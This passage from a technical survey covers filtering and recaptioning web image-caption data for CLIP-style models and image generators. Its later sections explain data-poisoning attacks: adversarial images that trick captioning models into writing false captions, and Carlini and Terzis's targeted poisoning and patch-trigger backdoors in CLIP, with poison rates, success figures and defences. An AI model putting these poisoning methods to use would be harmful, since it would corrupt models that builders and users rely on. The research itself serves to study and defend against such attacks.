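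For the last row of the table, Gadre and colleagues sorted the pool's images into 100,000 groups by visual similarity and kept only the groups closest to ImageNet's training photographs. This added 2.8 points on ImageNet but only 1.3 on the average of all 38 tasks, as expected, since the filter favours images like those in one of the tests. With the smallest pool, it lowered ImageNet accuracy from 5.1% to 3.9%, perhaps because only 1.4 million pairs were left.

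Removing mismatches probably helps, but a large part of the ImageNet gain from filtering can come from choosing suitable images. In the pool of 128 million pairs, Gadre and colleagues selected pairs by image, without any CLIP scores, after a simple check of each caption's language and length. ImageNet accuracy rose from 0.176 to 0.268, almost as much as with the CLIP-score filter (0.273), although this method never checks whether a caption fits its image. The CLIP-score filter did better on the 38-task average, scoring 0.328 against 0.312.

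Gadre and colleagues released the 1.4 billion pairs in the last row as DataComp-1B. The model trained on them scored 79.2% on ImageNet, against 75.5% for OpenAI's CLIP model of the same design and training budget. A model of the same design trained on the English part of LAION-5B, a larger dataset, scored 73.1%.

### Why filtering helps in the linear model

The linear model from the previous section isolates the effect of mismatches by leaving out the choice of pictures. In that model, training on all the pairs gives an error proportional to $1/(\eta\sqrt{n})$. Pareek and colleagues prove that filtering reduces this error, even when the scorer is trained on the same noisy data.

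They start from the score. Suppose the scorer already knows the right directions $U$ and $\tilde{U}$. Its score for an image $x$ and caption $\tilde{x}$ is then

$$S = x^{\top}U\tilde{U}^{\top}\tilde{x} = z^{\top}\tilde{z} + \text{terms that average zero}$$

where $z$ and $\tilde{z}$ are the $r$ numbers that describe the content of the image and of the caption. In a clean pair $\tilde{z} = z$, so the first term is a sum of $r$ squares and averages $r$. In a mismatched pair the two are independent and the score averages 0. If there is little irrelevant detail, the standard deviations are about $\sqrt{2r}$ for clean pairs and $\sqrt{r}$ for mismatched ones. With $r = 16$, clean scores centre on 16 with a spread of 5.7, and mismatched scores on 0 with a spread of 4, so a cut-off of 8 separates them fairly well. With $r = 4$ they overlap much more.

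Nobody starts out knowing $U$ and $\tilde{U}$, so Pareek and colleagues analyse a procedure that they call train-filter-train:

1. Train a first model on half of the pairs, mismatches included.
2. Use it to score the other half, and keep the pairs above a cut-off θ.
3. Train a second model on the kept pairs.

The first model can be used to score pairs because random mismatches weaken the signal without changing its direction. This shrinks every score by the same factor, so the ranking of the pairs doesn't change.

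The error of the second model depends on two quantities, the share of pairs that pass the cut-off, $K(\theta)$, and their average score, $m(\theta)$. The expected cross-covariance of the kept pairs is

$$\frac{m(\theta)}{r}\,U\tilde{U}^{\top}$$

so a higher average score means a stronger signal. The random scatter shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs kept, $nK(\theta)$. Dividing the scatter by the signal gives

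$$\text{error} \;\propto\; \frac{r}{m(\theta)}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,K(\theta)}}$$

With no filter, $K = 1$ and the average score is $\eta r$, because only clean pairs contribute. This gives the old rate of $1/(\eta\sqrt{n})$.

With the cut-off at $r/2$, halfway between the two averages, every kept pair scores above $r/2$, so the signal is at least half its full strength, however rare clean pairs were in the pool. At least half of the clean pairs pass, so $K$ is at least $\eta/2$, and the error is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{\eta n}$. An oracle that kept only the clean pairs would train on $\eta n$ pairs, so its error would scale no better with $\eta$.

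Lowering the cut-off to 0 gives the surprising result. At least half of all the pairs now pass, whatever η is. Their average score can't fall below a fixed positive number either, because every one of them scores above zero. Neither factor in the error shrinks to nothing as η falls, so the bound no longer contains η:

$$\text{error} \;\lesssim\; \min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{r\,D}{\eta\,n}},\;\; \sqrt{\frac{r^{3}D}{n}}\right\}$$

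Here $D$ is the larger of the image and text dimensions. The formula omits factors for irrelevant detail and a smaller term of order $1/n$. The second expression is smaller when η is below about $1/r^2$.

Filtering by score can beat the oracle because a caption from another page sometimes fits by chance. In the previous section's example, the content was a single number that separated outdoor scenes from indoor ones. A random caption for an outdoor photograph is an outdoor caption half the time, and a model can still learn about outdoor scenes from such a pair. The oracle discards the pair because the caption came from elsewhere, but the score filter keeps it. If 1% of a million pairs are clean, the oracle has 10,000 to work with. A cut-off of 0 keeps nearly all of those and about 495,000 chance matches. Each chance match carries a weaker signal than a clean pair, but there are almost 50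 times as many.

The formula gives the size of the effect for $r = 4$, assuming a perfect scorer and very little irrelevant detail. A lucky match then scores 1.5 on average and a clean pair scores 4. The table gives each method's error as a multiple of the error from training on $n$ perfectly clean pairs.

| Clean fraction η | Keep everything | Keep only clean pairs (oracle) | Keep pairs that score above 0 |
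|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10 | 3.6 |

In the actual procedure, the second model trains on only half the data, which would raise the values in the last column by about 40%. This increase would cancel the benefit of this cut-off at η = 0.5 but make little difference at η = 0.01. In Pareek and colleagues' test on ten million synthetic pairs, the error did rise with $1/\sqrt{\eta}$ at first, then levelled off.

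The theorem is weaker than it sounds because the first model still has to learn something from the unfiltered pairs, which takes on the order of $D/\eta^2$ pairs. So the error stops depending on η only above a dataset size that itself depends on η. Pareek and colleagues also leave open how the best cut-off depends on $n$ and η, although the two cut-offs above are enough to prove the bound.

The error measure is also lenient because, as the previous section noted, a method can do well on it without any pairing. This makes it less surprising that the error doesn't depend on η. Finally, the mismatches must be random. If many captions contain the same mistake, the first model learns it and gives those pairs high scores.

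### Images that contain their own caption

A real scorer can also give a high score for a reason that the linear model leaves out. CLIP can read, so a picture of the words "vintage wine" matches the caption "vintage wine" even if there is no wine in it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, inspected 500 pairs from LAION by hand and sorted them by what the caption matched:

| What the caption matches | Share of pairs |
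|---|---|
| The picture, with no printed text in it | 46.7% |
| Only text printed in the image | 20.7% |
| Both the picture and its printed text | 19.1% |
| The picture, which also has unrelated text | 9.8% |
| Nothing in the image | 3.7% |

Many of the images that match their captions by text alone are book covers. A contrastive model can match these by recognizing the printed words, so it learns little about what things look like. Maini and colleagues also experimented on captioned ImageNet photographs and found that images with only text did as much harm as mislabelled ones. Images that matched both visually and by text were about as useful as those that matched only visually, so removing every image that contains text would waste good data.

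T-MARS hides the text in each image before scoring. A detector finds the regions that contain writing, without reading them, and the program fills each region with the average colour of the surrounding pixels. The scorer then compares the masked image with the original caption. A book cover's score falls sharply, while a photograph of a wine bottle with a label keeps most of its score. The filter drops the lower-scoring half of the pairs, and the model trains on the unmasked versions of the rest.

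To test this, Maini and colleagues trained models on a 64-million-pair sample of LAION, with the same amount of training each time. Using all the pairs gave 20.4% accuracy on ImageNet. Keeping the half with the highest CLIP scores gave 20.1%, so raising the cut-off did not improve accuracy on data that LAION had already filtered by CLIP score. Removing every image whose text overlapped with its caption gave 23.1%, and T-MARS gave 25.8%.

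Wrong captions cannot account for most of that gain. LAION's own filter had left only 3.7% of pairs completely unrelated, a clean fraction of about 0.96. The linear model predicts that removing every remaining mismatch would reduce the error by about 2%. T-MARS gained mostly by removing pairs whose captions were right but which trained the model in the wrong skill. Which skills are wrong depends on the purpose, and Maini and colleagues call these pairs wasteful only for learning visual features. Someone who wants a model to read signs, or to draw legible ones, might well keep them.

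### A better classifier is not always a better filter

In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) found that a more accurate scorer often does not produce a better dataset. They used a range of CLIP models to filter DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs and trained a new model on each result. The new models' ImageNet accuracy was not correlated with that of the scorers. One scorer was 30% worse than OpenAI's models at classifying ImageNet photographs but produced an equally good training set.

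Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) report a more extreme case from the same pool in *CLIPLoss and Norm-Based Data Selection Methods for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*. They used three scorers with ImageNet accuracies of 45%, 63% and 75%, and kept the top 30% of pairs each time. The models trained on the filtered data reached 28.4%, 27.6% and 26.4% respectively, so more accurate scorers produced less accurate models. However, the scorer with 63% accuracy did best on the average of 38 tasks, so the safer conclusion is that classification accuracy is a poor guide for choosing a scorer.

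A model classifies a photograph by ranking a list of class names for that one image, but to filter a web crawl it has to score millions of different images and captions on the same scale. Those captions include file names, advertising and half-true descriptions, which classification tests never contain. Fang and colleagues attribute the difference between scorers mainly to training data quality.

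This led them to train a model only to score pairs, which they call a data filtering network. It is a small CLIP model trained on 357 million pairs with captions checked by people, then on three standard research datasets, including ImageNet. They applied it to the full DataComp pool and kept the top 15%. A model trained on the resulting dataset, DFN-2B, reached 81.4% on ImageNet, against 79.2% for the same design trained on DataComp-1B. The difference in average score across 38 tasks was smaller, 0.669 against 0.663. Training the scorer took less than a fiftieth of the compute needed to train the final model.

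The 357 million checked pairs were more useful for scoring than for training. When Fang and colleagues added them to DFN-2B, ImageNet accuracy stayed almost the same, at 81.3%. The checked pairs are private, but a scorer trained on about 30 million public pairs filtered the 128-million pool slightly better than OpenAI's model did (30.7% against 28.5%).

Fang and colleagues also tried scorers that use only the image and rate whether it resembles those in a good dataset. In the 128-million pool, the best of these raised ImageNet accuracy from 17.6% with no filter to 26.6%, while a comparable CLIP scorer reached 28.9%. As in DataComp's own experiments, most of the gain was possible without using the captions.

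### Correcting the score

Another way to improve a filter is to keep the scoring model but change the formula that computes the score. Cosine similarity has a known bias towards vague pairs. A caption that contains the word "image" is slightly similar to every picture, and a nearly blank picture is slightly similar to many captions, so such pairs can score well without matching.

Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, set out the mathematics behind this. The best measure of a match would be $R$, which, as in the previous section, is how many times more often a caption occurs with this image than in general. An ideally trained model satisfies

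$$\log R = \frac{s}{\tau} - \log Z(\text{image})$$

where $s$ is the cosine, τ is the temperature and $Z$ is a correction that differs from image to image. For a single image, the caption with the highest cosine is therefore the best match. But a filter compares pairs with different images, and there the cosine can rank them wrongly because it leaves out $Z$.

Wang and colleagues correct for this by subtracting what a pair's image and caption would score with other partners. Their normalised score for pair $i$, with its sign reversed so that higher is better, is

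$$s_{ii} - \frac{\tau}{2}\left[\log\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau} + \log\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}\right]$$

where $j$ runs over a batch of pairs that includes $i$. They average it over ten random batches. Apart from the factor τ and the sign, this is the loss that the scorer would have had on the pair during its own training.

In an invented example, τ = 0.01 and the batch has 1,000 other pairs. A vague pair has a cosine similarity of 0.27, and its image and caption each score 0.22 with every other partner. A specific pair has a cosine similarity of 0.25, but its image and caption each score 0.12 with every other partner. The plain cosine ranks the vague pair higher. The term to subtract is 0.29 for the vague pair and 0.25 for the specific one, which leaves −0.02 and 0.00, so the specific pair now ranks higher.

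In the 128-million pool, where dead links had left about 110 million pairs, keeping the best 30% by normalised score gave 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 26.4% for the plain score. The 38-task average rose from 32.2% to 32.9%. These gains are modest but require almost no extra computing. The larger improvement that Wang and colleagues emphasise, 5.3 points on ImageNet, also depends on a second filter, which keeps images that resemble the training images of the test tasks.

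They also compared published filters, including HYPE, on the full pool of 128 million pairs. HYPE, which other researchers developed, removes vague images and captions.

| Filter | ImageNet | Average of 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 25.8% |
| CLIP score | 27.3% | 32.8% |
| T-MARS | 33.0% | 36.1% |
| Data filtering network | 37.1% | 37.3% |
| Data filtering network and HYPE | 38.2% | 37.9% |
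| The same two, and Wang and colleagues' method | 38.2% | 38.8% |

Choosing the most informative pairs works much less well than filtering by CLIP score. Uchiyama and colleagues measured how strongly each caption narrows down the images that might go with it, and kept the top quarter, which can include very specific captions that belong to other pictures. In the smallest DataComp pool, the best version reached 3.3% on ImageNet, compared with 2.5% with no filter and 5.1% with the CLIP score filter.

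Recent papers address the limits of filtering by a single score. *InfCLIP* (2026) sorts pairs by CLIP score, trains models on successive tenths of the list, and warns that pairs at the very top can be trivial or redundant. *What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) proposes swapping single phrases in a caption to decide which pairs to keep, which could catch captions that are only partly wrong. CLIP score alone is still a standard baseline. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), an AI agent designs filters for the smallest DataComp pool and has to beat a filter that keeps the top 30% of pairs by CLIP score.

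### Filtering without a ready-made scorer

Nearly all of these results depend on a scorer already trained on hundreds of millions of other pairs. Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026), in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, point out that this makes filtering look more efficient than it is. Some of the benefit may come from knowledge that the scorer passes to the new model through its choice of pairs, and the usual comparisons don't count the data used to train the scorer.

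Their alternative resembles Pareek and colleagues' procedure, repeated many times with a single model. The model first trains on everything, then scores the whole dataset. The program adds a second copy of the top 30% to the full set and draws the next round's training examples from the mixture. The top-scoring pairs therefore appear twice as often, but no pair is permanently removed. The method keeps the rest because, early in training, the model gives low scores both to mismatched pairs and to correctly matched but hard ones. A pair wrongly ranked low in one round can move up in a later one.

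Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested this on the 11.5 million pairs that they could still download from DataComp's smallest pool, and trained for eight times as long as the benchmark prescribes:

| Training data | ImageNet | Average of 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 9.0% | 19.0% |
| Top 30% by OpenAI's scorer | 7.3% | 17.3% |
| All pairs, with OpenAI's top 30% doubled | 9.8% | 19.6% |
| Self-filtering, top 30% doubled | 9.6% | 19.2% |
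| New model trained on the final self-filtered mixture | 9.9% | 19.7% |

Self-filtering matched OpenAI's scorer without using outside data, but its improvement over no filtering is small. The improvement is clear on ImageNet. Apart from the low score in the second row, the differences in the 38-task average are smaller than the spread between repeated runs, which was about one point. Self-filtering also did better in a second test on the pool of 128 million pairs, the largest pool Nicolicioiu and colleagues have tried it on.

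The second row matters more for the case for filtering. With the benchmark's normal amount of training, the model trained on the top 30% of pairs by OpenAI's scorer averaged 15.8% across the 38 tasks, against 13.5% for the full pool. With eight times as much training, it did worse than the full pool, at 17.3% against 19.0%, after going through the same 3.4 million pairs about 30 times. Strict filtering helps when training is short compared with the supply of data. With longer training, a model eventually runs out of things to learn from the best pairs, and in this experiment it could still learn from the other 70%.

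## The view that captions should be rewritten

A strict filter discards most of a web crawl, images as well as captions. Recaptioning keeps each image and replaces its caption with one written by a vision-language model, which takes in an image and produces text. Most builders of image generators now do this. It fixes many mismatches and removes false captions written by attackers, but the captioning model also makes mistakes, and an attacker can cause more.

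### Repairing a pair instead of discarding it

Useless captions often belong to good photographs. Nguyen and colleagues randomly sampled pairs that a CLIP-score filter would discard. One photograph of a hairdresser at work had the caption "hair oil", which the captioning model BLIP2 replaced with "hair stylist using hair spray in beauty salon". A picture of a watch had only a product code, and BLIP2 described it as a men's chronograph. The method also works on web images that have no alt text. The new captions can be wrong, however. For a photograph of a house labeled "10840 SW 126th St photo067", BLIP2 produced "3344 sw 7th st, palm beach", which looks like an invented address.

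The linear model from the previous sections gives a rough estimate of how much rewriting could help. When half the captions in a dataset are right, a perfect filter leaves an error about 1.4 times as large as it would be if all of them were right. If a captioner instead relabels every image and gets 90% of them right, the error is only 1.1 times as large.

This comparison makes recaptioning look better than it is, because the model treats errors as random, while a captioner that confuses two species of bird will tend to do so on every photograph of them. The model also counts a vague caption such as "a small bird" as fully correct.

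### Mixing generated and web captions

Nguyen and colleagues tested recaptioning on DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs. Retrieval here is the average over two test sets, Flickr30K and MSCOCO.

| Training captions | ImageNet | Average of 38 tasks | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web captions, all pairs | 17.6% | 25.8% | 13.2% |
| Web captions, top 30% by CLIP score | 27.3% | 32.8% | 19.7% |
| Generated captions, all images | 28.1% | 35.7% | 41.7% |
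| Web captions for the top 30%, generated for the rest | 29.7% | 36.5% | 40.5% |
| The same, but dropping generated captions below the cut-off | 31.7% | 36.8% | 38.0% |

Generated captions doubled the retrieval score, but BLIP2 was trained on MSCOCO, which may have helped on the MSCOCO half of the test. The last row shows that filtering is still useful after recaptioning, at least for classification.

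These rows differ in their images as well as their captions. To separate the two effects, Nguyen and colleagues also replaced the captions of the 30% of images whose web captions matched best. ImageNet accuracy fell from 27.3% to 26.1%, while the 38-task average rose from 32.8% to 34.6% and retrieval improved by more than half. One likely reason for the ImageNet drop is that many ImageNet classes are particular breeds and species, which web captions often name.

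The advantage on ImageNet shrinks with scale. Generated captions alone did better than the top-30% filter in the pool of 12.8 million pairs (7.6% against 5.1%) and slightly better in the pool of 128 million. In the pool of 1.28 billion they did worse, at 48.7% against 57.8%, though the filtered mixture still scored higher than both, at 59.8%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that generated text becomes less varied relative to web text as the pool grows, since its number of different nouns and three-word sequences increases more slowly. Image quality may also matter more at that size, and training on every image includes the poor ones.

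A captioning model that scores higher on captioning tests can produce worse training captions. Fine-tuning BLIP2 on MSCOCO raised its score on a standard test of similarity to human captions from 80.6 to 119.7. But a CLIP model trained on the fine-tuned model's captions reached only 22.7% on ImageNet, compared with 28.1% using captions from the original BLIP2. The fine-tuned captioner produced 28% fewer distinct three-word sequences. Retrieval on Flickr30K improved from 50.7% to 54.9%, so the best captioner depends partly on what the trained model is for.

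Captioning also takes a lot of compute. For the pool of 1.28 billion, writing the captions took 4,740 GPU-hours, while computing CLIP scores took 725 and training one model took 960. A builder can spread that compute over many models by training them on the same captions.

### The DALL-E 3 experiments

Incomplete captions are a problem for image generators even when they are accurate. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, the 2023 report on OpenAI's generator DALL-E 3, Betker, Goh and colleagues say that web captions usually omit background objects, their number and position, colours, and any text in the picture. They trained a captioner, then fine-tuned one version to write short captions of the main subject and another to write long descriptions of the whole scene.

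They then trained three identical diffusion models on the same images, one with the original captions, one with 95% short generated captions, and one with 95% long generated captions. After training each model on about a billion examples, they generated 50,000 images with it and used CLIP score to measure how well the images matched their prompts. Both recaptioned models did slightly better than the baseline when prompted with original captions, and much better when prompted with long generated ones.

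The second test favours models that have trained on that kind of text, so the small gain in the first is the more cautious estimate. The captioner also works from CLIP's image embeddings, so a CLIP score could miss some of its mistakes. DALL-E 3 followed prompts far better than DALL-E 2. On long versions of the prompts in the DrawBench test, an AI judge accepted 81.0% of DALL-E 3's images, compared with 52.4% of DALL-E 2's. But DALL-E 3 had many other improvements, and Betker and colleagues warn against attributing the whole difference to the captions.

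Betker and colleagues kept 5% of the original captions because a generator can pick up a captioner's habits, such as starting every sentence with "a", and might work poorly with prompts that people write differently. They tried larger shares of original captions, but the mix with 95% generated captions gave the highest CLIP score.

### What generated captions lose

The captioner's weaknesses carried over to DALL-E 3. The captioner was unreliable at stating where objects were, and DALL-E 3 was unreliable with phrases such as "to the left of". The captioner also made up or omitted species names for plants and birds, and DALL-E 3 then struggled to draw particular species.

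*How to Train your Text-to-Image Model* (Brack, Katakol and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of the lost names. The web caption "white-bellied-blue-flycatcher-female-2" is awkward, but it identifies the bird's species and sex. A large captioner turned it into "a small bird with a grey body and a reddish-orange throat". Another caption, which mentioned Disney's *Mulan*, became a description of a warrior woman in a red robe. A generator trained only on the new captions has less chance to learn what a flycatcher or Mulan looks like.

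To measure the other effects, Brack and colleagues continued training an early Stable Diffusion model on a million images, changing only the captions. They tested each version with more than 1,000 prompts, each at four lengths. Captions from stronger models made the generator follow prompts better, but long, dense captions produced less attractive images, and short prompts gave bland, similar-looking results. Training on captions of random lengths avoided most of this trade-off. Caption wording also changed how often the model drew men or women in various occupations. These results come from a small, old model, which may be less able than newer ones to do well on all these measures at once.

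In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness with short prompts but recommend a different remedy. They trained generators on different mixtures of long and short generated captions and tested them on GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts about objects and their attributes, scored from 0 to 1. They then had a language model expand the prompts and tested the generators again.

| Share of long captions in training | Original short prompts | Expanded prompts |
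|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.73 |

Zeng and colleagues therefore train only on long captions and expand every user's prompt, as Betker and colleagues also proposed. However, a mixture with 60% long captions did just as well on expanded prompts and twice as well on short ones, so it would be the safer choice for anyone who can't control the prompts. The quality of the captioner also mattered, since captions from five models for the same images led to substantially different generators.

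Model builders have tried several ways to restore names and variety to rewritten captions. *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance* (2024) recaptioned a billion images with a model that also received the alt text and page title, with instructions to keep any brand name. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) gives its captioner the original caption and asks for captions of three lengths, then picks among them at random during training. For contrastive models, *Role-SynthCLIP* (2025) argues that fixed instructions produce repetitive, shallow captions, so it varies the viewpoint from which the captioner describes each image.

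### How common the practice is

*On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) reviews the documentation of 13 popular image generators released up to October 2024. The source of the captions is undisclosed for three of them, including FLUX. Two early versions of Stable Diffusion used web captions. The other eight, from DALL-E 3 onwards, used captions from a vision-language model. OpenAI and Google built their own captioners, and the other six generators used public ones.

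The practice has continued. *MONET* (2026), an open dataset for training generators, comes with captions from several models, and its builders trained a generator on equal shares of captions from the two most verbose models. Some builders also rewrite captions after filtering. *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?* (2024) recaptioned all of DataComp-1B, the set of well-matched pairs from the previous section, because many of its captions were still poor.

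Some recent work still uses alt text, though. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) pretrains its image encoder on the original alt text, then uses regenerated captions when it trains a model on images and text together. *Nucleus-Image* (2026), which introduces a generator trained on about 700 million images, keeps web captions that have a high match score. If the score is middling, a captioner improves the text using both the image and the old caption, in order to preserve names. If the score is low, the captioner writes a new caption without using the old one.

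### Why rewriting removes dirty-label poison

Dirty-label poison depends on the image generator training on false captions. Suppose an attacker publishes photographs of dogs with captions about a red bus. A captioner that works only from the image will write about a dog, and the generator never trains on the attacker's text. Rewriting captions this way works even if nobody has noticed the attack. It doesn't stop clean-label poison, such as the images made by a tool called Nightshade, because those captions are already right.

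The protection is complete only if the builder replaces every caption. With DALL-E 3's mixture, training would still use the attacker's caption about one time in twenty. Builders who have the captioner read the old caption to preserve names have to trust some of the web text, and the captioner could copy a false name. Wu and colleagues tested only pipelines that discard the web text, so their results don't show how much poison would get through in these cases.

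### Poisoning through the captioning model

Wu and colleagues mainly object that an attacker can make the captioner write the false caption. Small changes that a person would hardly notice can make a vision-language model describe an image as something else. A picture of a statue might get a detailed caption about a cat, and a generator trained on enough such pairs will draw statues when someone asks for a cat. The attacker has to alter the images, which takes more effort than writing false alt text, but no longer needs to control the captions.

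Three public captioners gave the altered images the intended false description 71% to 73% of the time in one dataset and 89% to 93% in another. Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned three generators on data that included such pairs, aiming to corrupt 25 concepts in each. They counted an attack as successful when a separate CLIP model classified the generated image as not showing the requested concept. The success rates were 95% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 94% for SDXL and 99% for FLUX. Images from an unpoisoned Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed the same check 9% of the time.

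These rates come from heavily poisoned data. Each concept had 125 poisoned pairs, and together they made up a quarter of the fine-tuning set (3,125 of 12,500 pairs). The researchers also used only images that had already fooled the captioner, whereas a real attacker would usually not know which ones had worked. With fewer poisoned pairs, the attack on Stable Diffusion 2.1 still succeeded 58% of the time at 25 pairs per concept and 82% at 50. In the one model they trained from scratch, 2.5% of the 500,000 pairs were poisoned, and the attack succeeded 97% of the time.

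In most of these tests the attacker had full access to the captioner, which is realistic for a public model but not for a company's private one. Wu and colleagues therefore adapted the attack and tried it on commercial captioning services from Google and Microsoft, which gave the false description for 45% and 42% of the altered images. When they trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the images that had received the false description, the attack on the generator succeeded 73% of the time with Google's captions and 82% with Microsoft's. They informed both companies, and Microsoft replied that the work had no security impact.

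### The cost of cleaning images first

A builder can try to disrupt the hidden changes before captioning. The simplest way is to give the captioner a compressed, blurred or noisy copy of each image, then train the generator on the original with the new caption. Wu and colleagues tested this against the basic attack and against attackers who had prepared for the defence. The table shows how often the captioner gave the false description and how often the attack on the generator then succeeded.

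| Change to the captioner's copy | False captions, basic attack | Generator attack, basic | False captions, prepared attacker | Generator attack, prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 4% | 89% | 94% |
| Blur | 11% | 9% | 42% | 76% |
| Added noise | 26% | 58% | 63% | 86% |

Compression stopped the basic attack completely but gave little protection against an attacker who expected it. It still seems worth doing because it has almost no downside.

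Using several captioners helped somewhat. Wu and colleagues generated three captions per image and made a fairly random choice among them, which cut the share of false captions under the prepared attack to 38% and the attack's success rate on the generator to 60%. Always choosing the caption with the highest CLIP score did worse, with 99% false captions and 84% success, because the attacker had prepared for that score too.

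Purification was the most effective defence. It adds noise to an image and uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, which should also remove the attacker's changes. Even with a prepared attacker, the captioner gave the false description for only 1.7% of the purified images. But purification also removed real detail, and the average CLIP score between the original images and their new captions fell from 0.31 to 0.24. With a typical cut-off of 0.2, a builder would then have to discard more than a quarter of the dataset. A generator trained on purified harmless images did visibly worse, and drew no birds when given a prompt about two small birds on rocks by the sea.

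That drop of 0.07 is larger than the gain from recaptioning in Nguyen and colleagues' sample, where generated captions scored about 0.04 higher than web captions. The comparison is rough because the images and captioners were different, and a purifier newer than the 2022 method might do less damage. Computing time is also an obstacle, since purifying 50,000 images took more than 26 days on one graphics card. At that speed, a dataset the size of Nucleus-Image's would take one card about a thousand years.

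## Deliberate mismatch as an attack on contrastive models

Many contrastive models still train directly on web captions, so an attacker can publish false captions without having to fool a captioning model. Carlini and Terzis argue that someone will probably do this. Nobody reviews the pairs before training, and automatic steps such as deleting duplicate images are meant only to catch accidents. An attacker who knows about a check can alter the data until it passes, and Carlini and Terzis expect this will always be possible with duplicate detectors.

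Carlini and Terzis used no new technique, but they found that poisoning a contrastive model takes very few pairs. Their attacks needed between 0.0001% and 0.01% of the training data. Earlier attacks that poisoned ordinary image classifiers without mislabeling any images needed about 1% on average, which would be four million of CLIP's 400 million pairs.

### Why the attack uses varied captions

For targeted poisoning, the attacker publishes one photograph, say of a dog, several times with different captions about a wrong class, such as basketball.

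An ordinary classifier can fit a false label only by changing how it handles the image, because the label is a fixed category. A contrastive model can also change how it handles the text. Given a dog photo with a caption about basketball, it could leave the photo's embedding where it is and move the caption's embedding towards those of dog photos. This reduces the loss just as well, but the model still classifies the photo as a dog, so the attack fails.

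Varied captions make that outcome less likely. Let $u$ be the embedding of the photo and $v_1, \dots, v_M$ the embeddings of its $M$ false captions. Early on, while the model still gives these captions almost none of the photo's share, each false pair pulls at nearly full strength. If the embeddings could move freely, the pulls over one pass through the data would be roughly

$$\text{pull on the photo} \propto \sum_{i=1}^{M} v_i, \qquad \text{pull on caption } i \propto u$$

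With a single caption, the photo and the caption pull on each other equally. With several captions, each one pulls on the photo, and these pulls add up because captions about basketball lie close together. If three captions have a hypothetical pairwise similarity of 0.7, the pull on the photo is 2.7 times the pull on any one caption. Ordinary pairs also help keep the captions in place, since the dataset contains real basketball photos with similar wording, and moving the text towards the dog would make the model worse on those pairs.

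Training on other dog photos partly counteracts the wrong association for the target photo, but a large network can learn an exception for one image. Carlini and Terzis attribute the attack's success to this kind of overfitting, which is stronger in contrastive models than in ordinary classifiers. The linear model from the earlier sections doesn't capture this effect, because in that model a wrong association in three out of three million pairs would disappear in the random scatter.

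Two other studies support parts of this explanation. In *Captured by Captions*, Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) measured memorisation by comparing how well a CLIP model matches a pair with how well a second model, trained without that pair, matches it. They shuffled the captions of 500 pairs and left 4,500 others correct. On their scale, memorisation averaged 0.586 for the mismatched pairs and 0.440 for the correct ones. They also found more memorisation in the text encoder than in the image encoder. That comparison wasn't limited to mismatched pairs, but it makes it plausible that the text encoder could learn a single false pair.

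Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Native Success*, tested which encoder contains the backdoor after an attack like Carlini and Terzis's. They combined encoders from a poisoned model and a clean one and tested each combination on a dataset with ten classes. With the poisoned image encoder and the clean text encoder, 99.99% of images with the trigger got the attacker's label. With the clean image encoder and the poisoned text encoder, 9.9% did, which is about chance. So the backdoor was in the image encoder, as the explanation predicts, although they had fine-tuned an existing model instead of training one from scratch.

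The location matters because developers often reuse CLIP's image encoder by itself. When Xiang and colleagues built a new classifier on the poisoned encoder's output, the backdoor still worked every time, but it had almost no effect when they used the same model for image–text retrieval.

### Results for a single photograph

Carlini and Terzis tested the attack on Conceptual Captions, which has 3 million pairs, and on a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. They trained CLIP models with a standard image encoder, ResNet-50, for 30 passes through the data. For each trial they picked a random photograph and a random wrong class from the thousand in ImageNet, then added between 1 and 512 poisoned pairs. The success rate is the share of 32 models that assigned the photograph to the chosen class.

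The attack succeeded 40% of the time with three poisoned pairs among the 3 million. With the same proportion of poisoned pairs, 15 among the 15 million, it succeeded 20% of the time. Both figures are rough because there were only 32 models, and the true rate behind the 40% could easily be 30% or 50%. Carlini and Terzis conclude that the larger dataset wasn't much harder to poison. A later section covers their tests of dataset size.

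The attack isn't reliable with so few pairs, but the attacker loses little if it fails, and adding pairs makes success more likely. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) measured a 93.75% success rate for targeted poisoning with no defence in place. The choice of captions also matters. In *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which also tested on Conceptual Captions, a baseline attack succeeded 62.5% of the time. Carefully selecting and rewording the captions raised this to more than 87.5%, and adding more than about 35 captions per image brought no further gain.

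### Backdoors, and why the success rates disagree

A backdoor works on any image that contains its trigger, so it is more useful to an attacker than an attack on a single photograph. To plant one, the attacker adds the same patch, which serves as the trigger, to many different photos and gives them all captions about the target class. The patch is the only thing the photos have in common, so it becomes the best predictor of those captions. Clean pairs don't contain the patch, so they don't contradict the association.

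Carlini and Terzis used a checkerboard of 16 × 16 pixels, about half a percent of the image's area, as the backdoor trigger. Each model could carry only one such backdoor in this design, so they trained 32 new models for each poisoning rate, using about 10,000 GPU-hours in total. With 300 poisoned pairs in 3 million, or 0.01%, the backdoor worked about 50% of the time. The poisoned models were not measurably less accurate on ordinary images, so a standard test would not have revealed the backdoor.

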